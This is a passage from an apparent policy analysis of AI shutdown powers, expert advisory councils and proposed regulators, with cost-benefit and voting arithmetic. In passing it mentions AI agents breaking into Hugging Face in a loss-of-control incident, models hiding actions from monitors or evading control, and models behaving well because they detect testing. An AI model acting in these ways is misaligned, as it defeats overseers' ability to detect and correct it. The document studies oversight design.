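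In Britain, the amendment that Alex Sobel backed in May would have let ministers turn off data centres as well as AI models in an emergency. An order to a data centre does not depend on a developer's cooperation. But British ministers have authority only over data centres in Britain, so a model that runs mainly in the United States would keep running. The government refused to take the power in September.

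Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first ask for documents, evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the company. It can act before any harm has occurred. A large provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

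The European procedure is better suited to withdrawing a model that is too dangerous to remain on sale than to stopping one that is already attacking a network. Because the power applies to the European market, withdrawal would not stop a company from running the model elsewhere or keeping it for its own research.

| Power | Who decides | What has to be true first | Position in early December 2026 |
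|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | The developer's own written conditions, or a breach of the law | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Export directive | Department of Commerce | An asserted threat to national security | Imposed 12 June, lifted 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside testing | In a House committee |
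| California's report | State officials | An emergency, and a company that refuses to act | Recommendation |
| British amendment | Ministers | An emergency | Refused by the government |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | In force |

The federal bill requires the most definite proof, and the export directive required the least. A court can check definite proof more easily, but an official who has to wait for it will often be too late.

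### When an order is worth its cost

Suppose that shutting down a model for a day would cost its customers and developer $0.5 billion. Officials fear that the model is about to cause $100 billion in harm, and they think an order would have a 50% chance of averting it. If *p* is the probability that the harm is really coming, the expected benefit of the order is

*p* × 0.5 × $100 billion = *p* × $50 billion.

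The expected harm exceeds the $0.5 billion cost of a shutdown when the probability of harm, *p*, is above 1%. An official could therefore be right to shut down a model that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. At $0.5 billion a day, that would have cost $9 billion, and the order would have needed a probability above 18%, assuming that a longer outage made it no more effective. This is a strong argument for short orders that officials have to justify again if they want to extend them. Weak evidence can justify a one-day shutdown without justifying an 18-day one, and officials can use the first day to find out whether the threat is real.

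A milder measure can also be better than a full shutdown that passes the test. Suppose that throttling the model would cost only $0.05 billion and have a 30% chance of averting the harm. It is worth doing once the probability exceeds about 0.17%. Moving from throttling to a full shutdown costs another $0.45 billion and raises the chance of averting the harm by 20 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if

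*p* × 0.2 × $100 billion > $0.45 billion,

or when *p* is above 2.25%. At a probability of 1.5%, a shutdown is better than doing nothing, but throttling is better still. The Act's demand for a proportionate response makes sense in these terms, provided the official actually compares the alternatives.

If an authority followed this rule and ordered 50 one-day shutdowns, each at a 2% probability of a real threat, it should expect 49 of them to be unnecessary. The 50 orders would cost $25 billion in total. They would have an even chance of stopping the one real threat expected among them, for an expected benefit of $50 billion, twice the cost. But the public would mostly see expensive mistakes, and after a few of them an official might stop giving orders.

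These sums leave out some of the harm a false alarm can do. Customers who have lost a service may move to a Chinese or open-weight model that no American official can switch off. The authority also has to guess the probability, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. In June, the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether a jailbreak was grave or trivial. When officials issue an order, they should at least write down their estimate and its basis, so that a reviewer can compare it with what happened.

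Attackers could also exploit a shutdown power. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the switch itself as a danger in its headline. For example, someone impersonating the department could forge an order and make a company turn off a model that hospitals and power companies rely on. Developers and officials can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how to verify an order through two separate channels. The verification should take minutes.

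### Due process

American law does not always require a hearing before the government acts in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health officials seize and destroy food that they judged unfit to eat, because the owner could challenge the decision in court afterward. It would be reasonable to let officials shut down an AI model that might be attacking a hospital network on the same terms. Automatically suspending every shutdown order during an appeal would defeat the purpose of issuing it.

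The protection then has to come soon after the order, and the Act is weak on this. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown on 1 March. The company petitions on 3 March and may wait until 8 March for an answer from the same department that issued the order. At $0.5 billion a day, the outage would have cost $3.5 billion by then. The company can go to the appeals court without waiting for that answer, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Legislators could make each order lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extends it.

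The judge would also need a suitable standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the party making a claim has to show that it is more likely true than not. Few shutdown orders based on a 2% risk could pass that test, even when they are justified. Because the Act requires an incident, the court has a question it can readily decide, such as whether a model hid its actions from a monitor. Under a law that allowed preventive orders, the court would have to decide whether officials had reasonable evidence of a serious risk and whether a less drastic measure would have dealt with it.

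The bill requires a company to warn its customers about a shutdown order as far as practicable, but only the company may petition for reconsideration or seek review under the Act. A hospital that could show that patients were at risk would have to persuade the developer or the department to take up its case. The bill also offers no compensation for a mistaken order. Compensating customers for their losses would be fair and would make officials consider the cost, though it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

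### Political misuse and speech

The events of 2026 suggest how a shutdown power could be misused for political ends. Months before the June order, the Pentagon had tried, probably unlawfully, to blacklist Anthropic. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, writing that the decision proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have sincerely believed that Fable 5 was dangerous, but Anthropic had good reason to doubt their sincerity after its quarrel with the administration.

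The Kill Switch Act would improve on this, since the Secretary would have to identify an incident and report to Congress. But the three officials involved all serve under the president, and the ground for loss of control is loose enough that a determined Secretary could probably find an incident at any large developer. The danger is that the Secretary could choose which developers to pursue. Requiring a minimum level of harm for that ground would narrow the choice, as would requiring the Secretary to explain why other models with the same fault may keep running. California's condition that a company must first refuse to act would also help.

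Free speech objections are strongest against the parts of a shutdown power that single out individuals. Under the Act, companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law, or merely a violation of the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order these suspensions after a covered incident, but an official might also request them before one, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the department might agree. A government could use this to cut off a journalist or campaigner who relies on AI. Legislators could avoid the problem by limiting the provision to accounts involved in an incident and requiring that the owners be told why they have lost access.

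Shutting down a whole model also affects speech, because it stops millions of lawful conversations along with the dangerous ones. American sanctions law has an exception that bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", and the company Legion Legaltech relied on that idea when it sued over the Fable order on 23 June. According to Harvard Law Review, the model and its answers arguably fall within this exception. The Commerce Department's export rules have a similar exception for software that has already spread widely.

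The government could more easily defend an order that concerned what a model does, such as breaking into computers, and left people free to use the model for everything else. Disabling an agent's tools would often achieve this. A complete shutdown is easier to defend when officials can show that they considered a narrower measure of this kind and had good reason to think the model would get around it.

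## Expert councils that assess and advise

An official who can order a shutdown has to decide whether the danger is real, and governments have set up several expert councils to help with such judgements. The councils' advice is not binding, so even if every member agreed that a model was too dangerous to run, it would keep running until a company, an official or a court acted on that advice.

Some councils summarise the science for all governments, while others advise one government on what to do. The European Union has given one council the right to formally alert a regulator, but the regulator decides whether to act.

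| Body | Main job | Size | Who chooses the members | Access to company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise the science | 40 | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No right to it |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science | More than 100 contributors | The chair's team; governments nominate advisers | No right to it |
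| EU scientific panel | Advise the regulator and alert it to risks | Up to 60 | European Commission | Can ask the Commission to demand information |
| California's expert group | Advise one state on new rules | 4 | The governor | No right to it |

### Two summaries of the science

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, an open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates, with no more than two of any nationality, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

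The United States, the country with the most authority over the leading AI developers, opposed the UN's artificial intelligence panel before its first meeting. It demanded a vote on the panel's appointment, which would normally pass without one. The General Assembly approved the appointment by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

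The panel could hardly overreach, because it cannot set or enforce rules and its mandate bars it from recommending particular policies. It writes an annual report and shorter briefs that summarise existing research. It is not allowed to cover military uses, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, for example, is outside its scope.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its first report in July, about three months after its first meeting. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to decide well but may get it too late for the decision to matter. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is a good reason for a global panel, because a small country can get the same assessment as a large one without building its own institute.

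The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, appeared on 21 September, two months after OpenAI said its models were responsible. According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members concluded that three conditions for losing control had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They also warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. These findings could help a legislature write better rules, but they came far too late to inform the decision about whether to halt the agents.

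The International AI Safety Report predates the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent writers decide what goes in. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers its benefits and effects on jobs, languages and human rights.

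Bengio chairs this report too, and the UN panel cites it as a source, so a minister should count agreement between the two documents as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

### The EU panel's alerts

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of any AI provider. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

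The Commission can then use its powers under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model, or ignore the alert. But an official who ignored it would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them, so an alert carries more weight than a paragraph in an annual report.

The second ground for an alert could partly make up for the weakness of compute thresholds. If a distilled model fell below the European threshold, the panel could still alert the Commission that it was as capable as the original, and the Commission could classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

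The panel's members first need a reason to suspect something. They can ask the Commission to demand information they need from a company, which may give them access to unpublished evidence that the other three bodies lack. They would still have trouble with the hypothetical research model, because outsiders may not know it exists and the Act may not cover it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well alerts work.

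### California's 60 days

Governor Newsom's order of 18 September gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to produce recommendations "in consultation with national experts". The agency had to consider whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having verifiers check the safety documents that companies file;
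- requiring a kill switch and having a verifier check continually that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more cases of loss of control.

Newsom named his advisers five days later, leaving them less than eight weeks. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed the national registry; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. They know a great deal about governance and regulation. None is primarily a machine-learning engineer, although one of the main questions was whether a kill switch is technically feasible. Newsom's office promised that they would consult technical researchers.

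The report came out on 18 November, 61 days after the order. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the panel of experts drew up the recommendations, but the Governor of California states that the agency developed the report in consultation with the panel and the state's emergency office. The difference matters because experts who advise on a report do not necessarily agree with every line of it.

The recommendations go well beyond the four questions. The report proposes letting the state order emergency shutdowns and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The disclosure requirement would be directly relevant to the hypothetical research model. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

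So far the advice has led only to promises, including one from the governor-elect. Newsom also urged Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework, or at least treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Advice from an earlier California group led to a law. Newsom convened the group after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. The Governor of California (2025) published the group's draft report in March 2025 and invited public comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June, and Newsom signed SB 53, which built on the report, that September. The process took about nine months from veto to final report and gave outsiders a chance to object, which the 60-day process did not.

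It is harder to tell whether the experts changed the governor's mind in 2026. His September order shows that he had moved towards a kill switch before he appointed anyone to advise on it. He also chose the questions and the advisers, and many people expect him to run for president. The recommendations may still be right, but a legislator should examine the reasons for them rather than rely on the four advisers' reputations.

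### Councils that governments closed

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board. The board helped write a voluntary framework for using AI in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, which the department published that November. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the same department order shutdowns without requiring it to consult outside experts first.

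The British government set up its AI Council in 2019. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap that called for a national AI strategy, and ministers appear to have listened, since they published one that September. The government closed the council in 2023, as it was turning its attention to frontier models and setting up a new taskforce to study them.

Both bodies existed at ministers' discretion, so later ministers could close them without asking a legislature. A council set up by statute is harder to close, and the statute can also make its advice harder to ignore. Britain's Climate Change Committee cannot bind ministers either, but the law requires the government to reply to its annual progress reports, and to publish its reasons if it sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one the committee recommends. Ministers have generally accepted the recommended budgets, though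 the committee has often found their policies too weak to meet them. A legislature could similarly require the government to respond publicly to an AI council, within days if the council issues an urgent warning.

### When a council judges better than one expert

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed when a group is more reliable than its members. Suppose the question has a right answer, yes or no, and nine people vote on it independently. Each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

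| Members who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 25.1% |
| Exactly 6 | 25.1% |
| Exactly 7 | 16.1% |
| Exactly 8 | 6.0% |
| All 9 | 1.0% |
| At least 5 | 73.3% |

If nine council members vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 41 such members, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time. A council's majority is therefore more reliable than its individual members only if they are right more than half the time.

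Independence is the difficult condition for an AI council to meet, because its members may all depend on the same data from the same company. Suppose the data point the right way in five cases out of eight. When they do, each member is right 90% of the time, and when they mislead, only 10% of the time. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, since

0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6.

But the members now tend to be right or wrong together, so a majority vote of nine members is right only about 62% of the time. Adding members barely helps, because the data are right only 62.5% of the time and no council can be right more often than that.

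A council that depends on a developer's own tests would gain more from a second source of evidence than from more members. Even one inspector may be more useful than a large panel. If someone who has examined the model directly is right 80% of the time, it would take a majority vote of 17 independent members, each right 60% of the time, to match them.

Advisers who know one another's work also tend to make the same mistakes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of California's earlier group, co-wrote the registry proposal with Hadfield, a member of the later group. Discussion can reduce independence further, because people tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the best reputation. Members can limit this by writing down their estimates privately before they meet and revising them afterwards.

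A council should also report probabilities instead of voting on whether a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a one-day shutdown was justified whenever the chance of disaster was above 1%. Suppose all nine members correctly put the chance at 5%. They would all vote no if asked whether the model will probably cause a disaster, and an official might take the vote as advice to leave it running.

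### Ties to industry

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. The Homeland Security board included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These executives could explain what their companies were able to do, but were badly placed to judge which of those things should be required.

A few partisan members can make a council much less likely to reach the correct conclusion. Suppose a model is dangerous, but two of the nine members always side with its developer. At least five of the other seven must then be right for the council to reach the correct conclusion, which lowers the chance from 73% to 42%. With four such members, all five of the others must be right, and the chance falls below 8%.

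Excluding everyone with industry experience might leave a council with less knowledgeable members. If each member's accuracy fell from 60% to 55%, a majority of nine would be right about 62% of the time. That is still much better than 42%, so the EU's rule that members must be independent of providers looks sensible. Company engineers can still give evidence to a council without voting.

The UN panel relies more on disclosure. Its members, who include people from the private sector according to its *Panel Members* page, must declare any interests that could create a conflict. Donors can also compromise a council. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but public funding would remove the suspicion.

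An international council has to guard against the interests of governments as well as those of companies. Ukraine abstained in the vote to appoint the panel because, according to its delegate, the expert Russia had nominated was closely linked to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

### Slowness and disagreement

AI can change substantially between annual reports. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three to eight times in a year. Briefs and alerts are quicker than annual reports, but a two-month investigation is too slow to help an official who must decide the same day.

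A council could keep a few members on call who have security clearance and permission to see the evidence, and it could publish a full assessment later. Small groups are less reliable, so their advice should support only temporary measures, such as a shutdown that lapses after a day unless the full council has reviewed the case.

Disagreement among experts need not delay a decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 0.3% and another at 3%, and an official has no reason to trust one more than the other. The average is 1.65%, which is above the 1% threshold for a one-day shutdown. The official can order the shutdown without waiting for the experts to agree, and use the day to find out why they differ.

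Officials need to know where a council's experts disagree. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. This allowed 40 people to finish a report in three months, but readers cannot easily see who doubted which finding, or how strongly. Before the panel began work, Britain's delegate urged its members to publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. A council could also publish the range of its members' estimates, with signed dissents where those estimates differ widely.

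### Rule by experts

Even if a council's members were independent and estimated every risk correctly, critics could object that nobody elected them. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. For example, a council might correctly estimate that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and a much better chance of curing several diseases. Whether to run the model would still depend on how people weigh those outcomes and who would bear the harm, and experts have no special authority on either question.

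Defenders of advisory councils can reply that elected politicians still make the decision. Legally, this is a good answer. In practice, advice may come close to an order, because a minister who overrules a council and turns out to be wrong may lose their career, while one who follows bad advice can blame the council. The objection also becomes stronger whenever a legislature makes a council's warnings harder to ignore.

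One remedy is for the council to estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and for a body with a better claim to represent the public, most obviously the legislature, to decide how much risk to accept. The legislature could set limits in advance, such as the level of risk above which officials must act, instead of leaving the council to choose them during an emergency.

Citizens' assemblies could help the legislature do this. Organisers choose members of the public by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence from experts and advocates before making recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people in 2024 to discuss AI. An assembly on frontier AI could consider how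 much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety, which the opinion polls have not covered in any detail.

An assembly would need some independence from the expert council. If the council chose all the evidence, assembly members could end up repeating the experts' values as well as their facts, so members should be able to call their own witnesses. They would not need to see company secrets, because they would judge what level of risk is acceptable, not whether a particular model exceeds it.

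Politicians can ignore a citizens' assembly as easily as an expert council. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but his government and parliament then weakened many of them. A citizens' assembly on AI would deserve a prompt public reply as much as an expert council would, but it would have no better claim to make law, since its members are also unelected.

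## Bodies with power to license, inspect and block

An expert council can warn that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to act on the warning. Most recent proposals would give that job to a permanent body with its own staff, steady funding and the right to examine a model before its public release. A government agency could approve models itself, or the work could go to an industry-funded standards body supervised by the government, licensed private firms, or examiners working inside the companies.

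Extending the example of the hypothetical research model helps to compare these designs. Its developer starts training it on 1 February 2027 and puts 5,000 copies to work on a successor on 1 June. Suppose the company then decides to sell the model after all, from 1 October. A body that sees models only 30 days before release would first examine this one on 1 September, when the copies had already been designing its successor for three months.

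### Approval by a government regulator

The history of drug approval shows why it matters what the law allows when a regulator does nothing. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under the law at the time, it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for FDA approval, a rule that still applies.

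Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar a company from releasing a product until the regulator approves it, as modern drug rules do. The table compares these bills with other plans for a government regulator.

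| Proposal | Who would run it | What must happen first | What it could block | Timetable or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | An Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | The largest developers hire a licensed verifier | Training, internal use or release, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Main rules due within 180 days; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release | Release | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
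| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department | Government tests before internal use and before release | Release; other activity in an emergency | Emergency power almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A Cabinet-level Department of AI | – | Superintelligence, permanently | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |
| California AI Safety Commission | Seven commissioners whom state leaders appoint | 14 or 45 days' notice of a major increase in capability | The increase, for up to 180 days | Would start work within 180 days of a vote |
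| Amodei's outline | The federal government | Risk assessments and outside tests | Risky training | Essay, November 2026 |

A release licence, as in the MONITOR Act, would determine whether the hypothetical model could go on sale on 1 October. By then the company might already have a stronger successor, which would not need a licence until it was also ready for sale.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would get involved earlier, testing the model before the 5,000 copies started work on 1 June. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of the bill in November and then a discussion draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also require a company to keep people involved in its research and to limit how fast its models improve. Hashim and colleagues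 point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Its main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its duties begin. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, long after the hypothetical model had gone on sale. If task length kept doubling every four to seven months, the pace the UN panel cited, leading systems would by then complete tasks about six to 23 times as long as when the bill was signed. CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write the standards, but companies could start sending the authority a brief notice before internal use long before any standard was ready. In the meantime, the government would have only its emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reserves for models that pose "a serious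 and immediate danger".

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, has the most carefully designed emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would let the Secretary act before an incident and against a laboratory that sells nothing.

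Much would depend on the word "imminent", which the July summary defines as "present or impending". If tests in June showed that the research model could break into most corporate networks, the Secretary could argue that the risk was already present. The company would reply that nobody was planning an attack. A court might agree with either side, so Congress should settle the question in the bill's text. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining. Hashim and colleagues rate the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

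Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any of these bills by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A department has more money and standing than an office inside the Commerce Department. However, a president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at any time, which is a drawback after the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic. The ban would also be hard to apply to the hypothetical company. Its present model might fall short of superintelligence while the successor became superintelligent halfway through training, before anybody had tested it, so officials would have to stop the training run based on a forecast.

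### A commission for California

Alexander Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot initiative that he submitted in December 2025 and amended in January 2026, describes a state regulator in unusual detail. The governor would appoint three of the seven commissioners, the attorney general two, and the leaders of the two houses of the legislature one each. Commissioners would serve six-year terms, the state could remove them only for cause, and they could not work for a frontier company for five years afterwards. These protections against both politicians and industry are stronger than those in any of the federal proposals.

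The commission's power to block is much weaker. A company would have to give notice before a "capability expansion", which under the interim rules would include training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or letting a model improve itself. Companies that the commission had certified as following the best available practices would give 14 days' notice, and others 45. An uncertified company would have to announce the hypothetical training run by 18 December 2026 and give notice by 17 April 2027 that the copies would start designing a successor. If the commission did nothing, the company could go ahead, much as drug makers could under the drug law of 1938.

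The commission could delay an uncertified company for up to 180 days, but only if a certified competitor had shown that better practices were feasible. It could never delay the whole industry. Oldham wants to stop careless companies from overtaking careful ones, and the rule would probably do that. But the company with the best practices would face almost no ordinary delay, even if those practices were not good enough for the model it was building. The commission could try to address this by classing self-improvement as a high-risk expansion that needs its approval. It could also issue an emergency order, which would last 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended it.

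Another clause forbids the commission from delaying a company through "requests for excessive information". It is meant to stop officials from refusing a project without saying so, which is a real abuse. But thalidomide's manufacturer complained about such requests, and under this rule it could have taken Kelsey to court.

### What Amodei and Anthropic have asked for

Dario Amodei outlined legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a model finished training on 31 May, for example, its copies could not start work on its successor until between 30 July and 29 August. Evaluators could test the model during the wait.

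A month earlier, Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a much narrower draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Legislators could reasonably ask which version the company will now lobby for.

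### What drug approval can teach

Drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications since 1992, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Fees do not give a company much influence over a particular decision, because it pays whether or not the drug is approved and cannot apply to another agency instead. A tight deadline seems the greater danger, since a reviewer who runs out of time feels pressure to approve.

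The usual timetable for drug approval would be too slow for AI. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, so to sell the research model on 1 October 2027, the company would have had to apply in December 2026, before it started training it.

The FDA's rule for clinical trials is a better precedent. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it must send the agency its plans and wait 30 days, and the agency can put the trial on hold. If the same rule applied to internal use, the company could file when training ended on 31 May and start its copies on 30 June unless the regulator objected. The regulator would have to be competent enough to spot a problem in a month. Silence would count as permission, as it did in 1960, but a second check would follow before the product reached the public.

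Drug trials have no close equivalent in AI. The pill a patient buys is the same as the pill in the trial, whereas new agent software can change what a model does after approval. Trials also measure harms common enough to show up among a few thousand patients, but a model that behaves well in a million test runs may still fail in circumstances nobody thought to test, or may have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

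Staffing would limit any government regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for testing before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. California's commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), and companies would generally cover this cost through fees and penalties. At $1 million a year each, which is not unusual in this industry, a $50 million budget would pay for fewer than 50 specialists. Oldham's text would at least let the commission pay more than normal state salaries.

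### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms must join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

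The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* describes a proposed oversight body funded mostly by the AI laboratories. Independent experts would dominate its board, which would also include members from government and the open-source community. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyberattack skills, biological and nuclear risks, and deception. Later, frontier models would have to pass before entering the American market. The body would update its tests every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Startups and academics would be exempt.

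Under the plan, a private body can pay competitive salaries without waiting for Congress, and can change a test in weeks, while a government agency might need months to change a rule. Legislation could also reduce the legal risk for rivals that agree to slow down. If they do so privately, they risk lawsuits like the one subscribers filed in September. American courts have allowed self-regulation of securities markets that competition law might otherwise forbid, largely because Congress authorised it and the SEC supervises it.

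The Next Web asks whether a body that the laboratories fund could ever tell them to stop. This depends on whether a laboratory can leave the body. If five laboratories funded it equally under the voluntary scheme, one that disliked a decision could leave and take 20% of the budget with it. A brokerage cannot leave FINRA without giving up its business. Membership and fees would therefore have to be compulsory from the start, even if the tests were voluntary at first.

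Even with compulsory fees, a body with five AI laboratories as members would depend on each one much more than FINRA depends on any of its 3,000 brokerages. Each laboratory would be a major source of income, expertise and probably future jobs for the body's staff. FINRA's staff can also compare each firm with hundreds of others, which would be impossible with five members.

FINRA's record also shows the risk of a narrow mandate. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering one of the largest frauds in history. The fraud was in his investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority. A body that tested only models bound for the American market would have a similar limit. It would receive the research model on 1 September and could test it thoroughly without learning what the 5,000 copies had been building since June.

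In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerages, probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator would probably face the same limit, so a public official would have to confirm any order that kept a model off the market.

### Licensed private verifiers

The government could also license private organisations to check developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, told Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" could. Competing verifiers might invent better tests than a single agency would. They might also compete by being lenient, because the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier.

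Several governments are already moving this way. California's SB 813 sets standards for verifiers, but the state does not yet require frontier developers to use one. As first introduced in 2025, the bill would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Developers would then have had a reason to get certified, and a strong reason to choose a lenient verifier.

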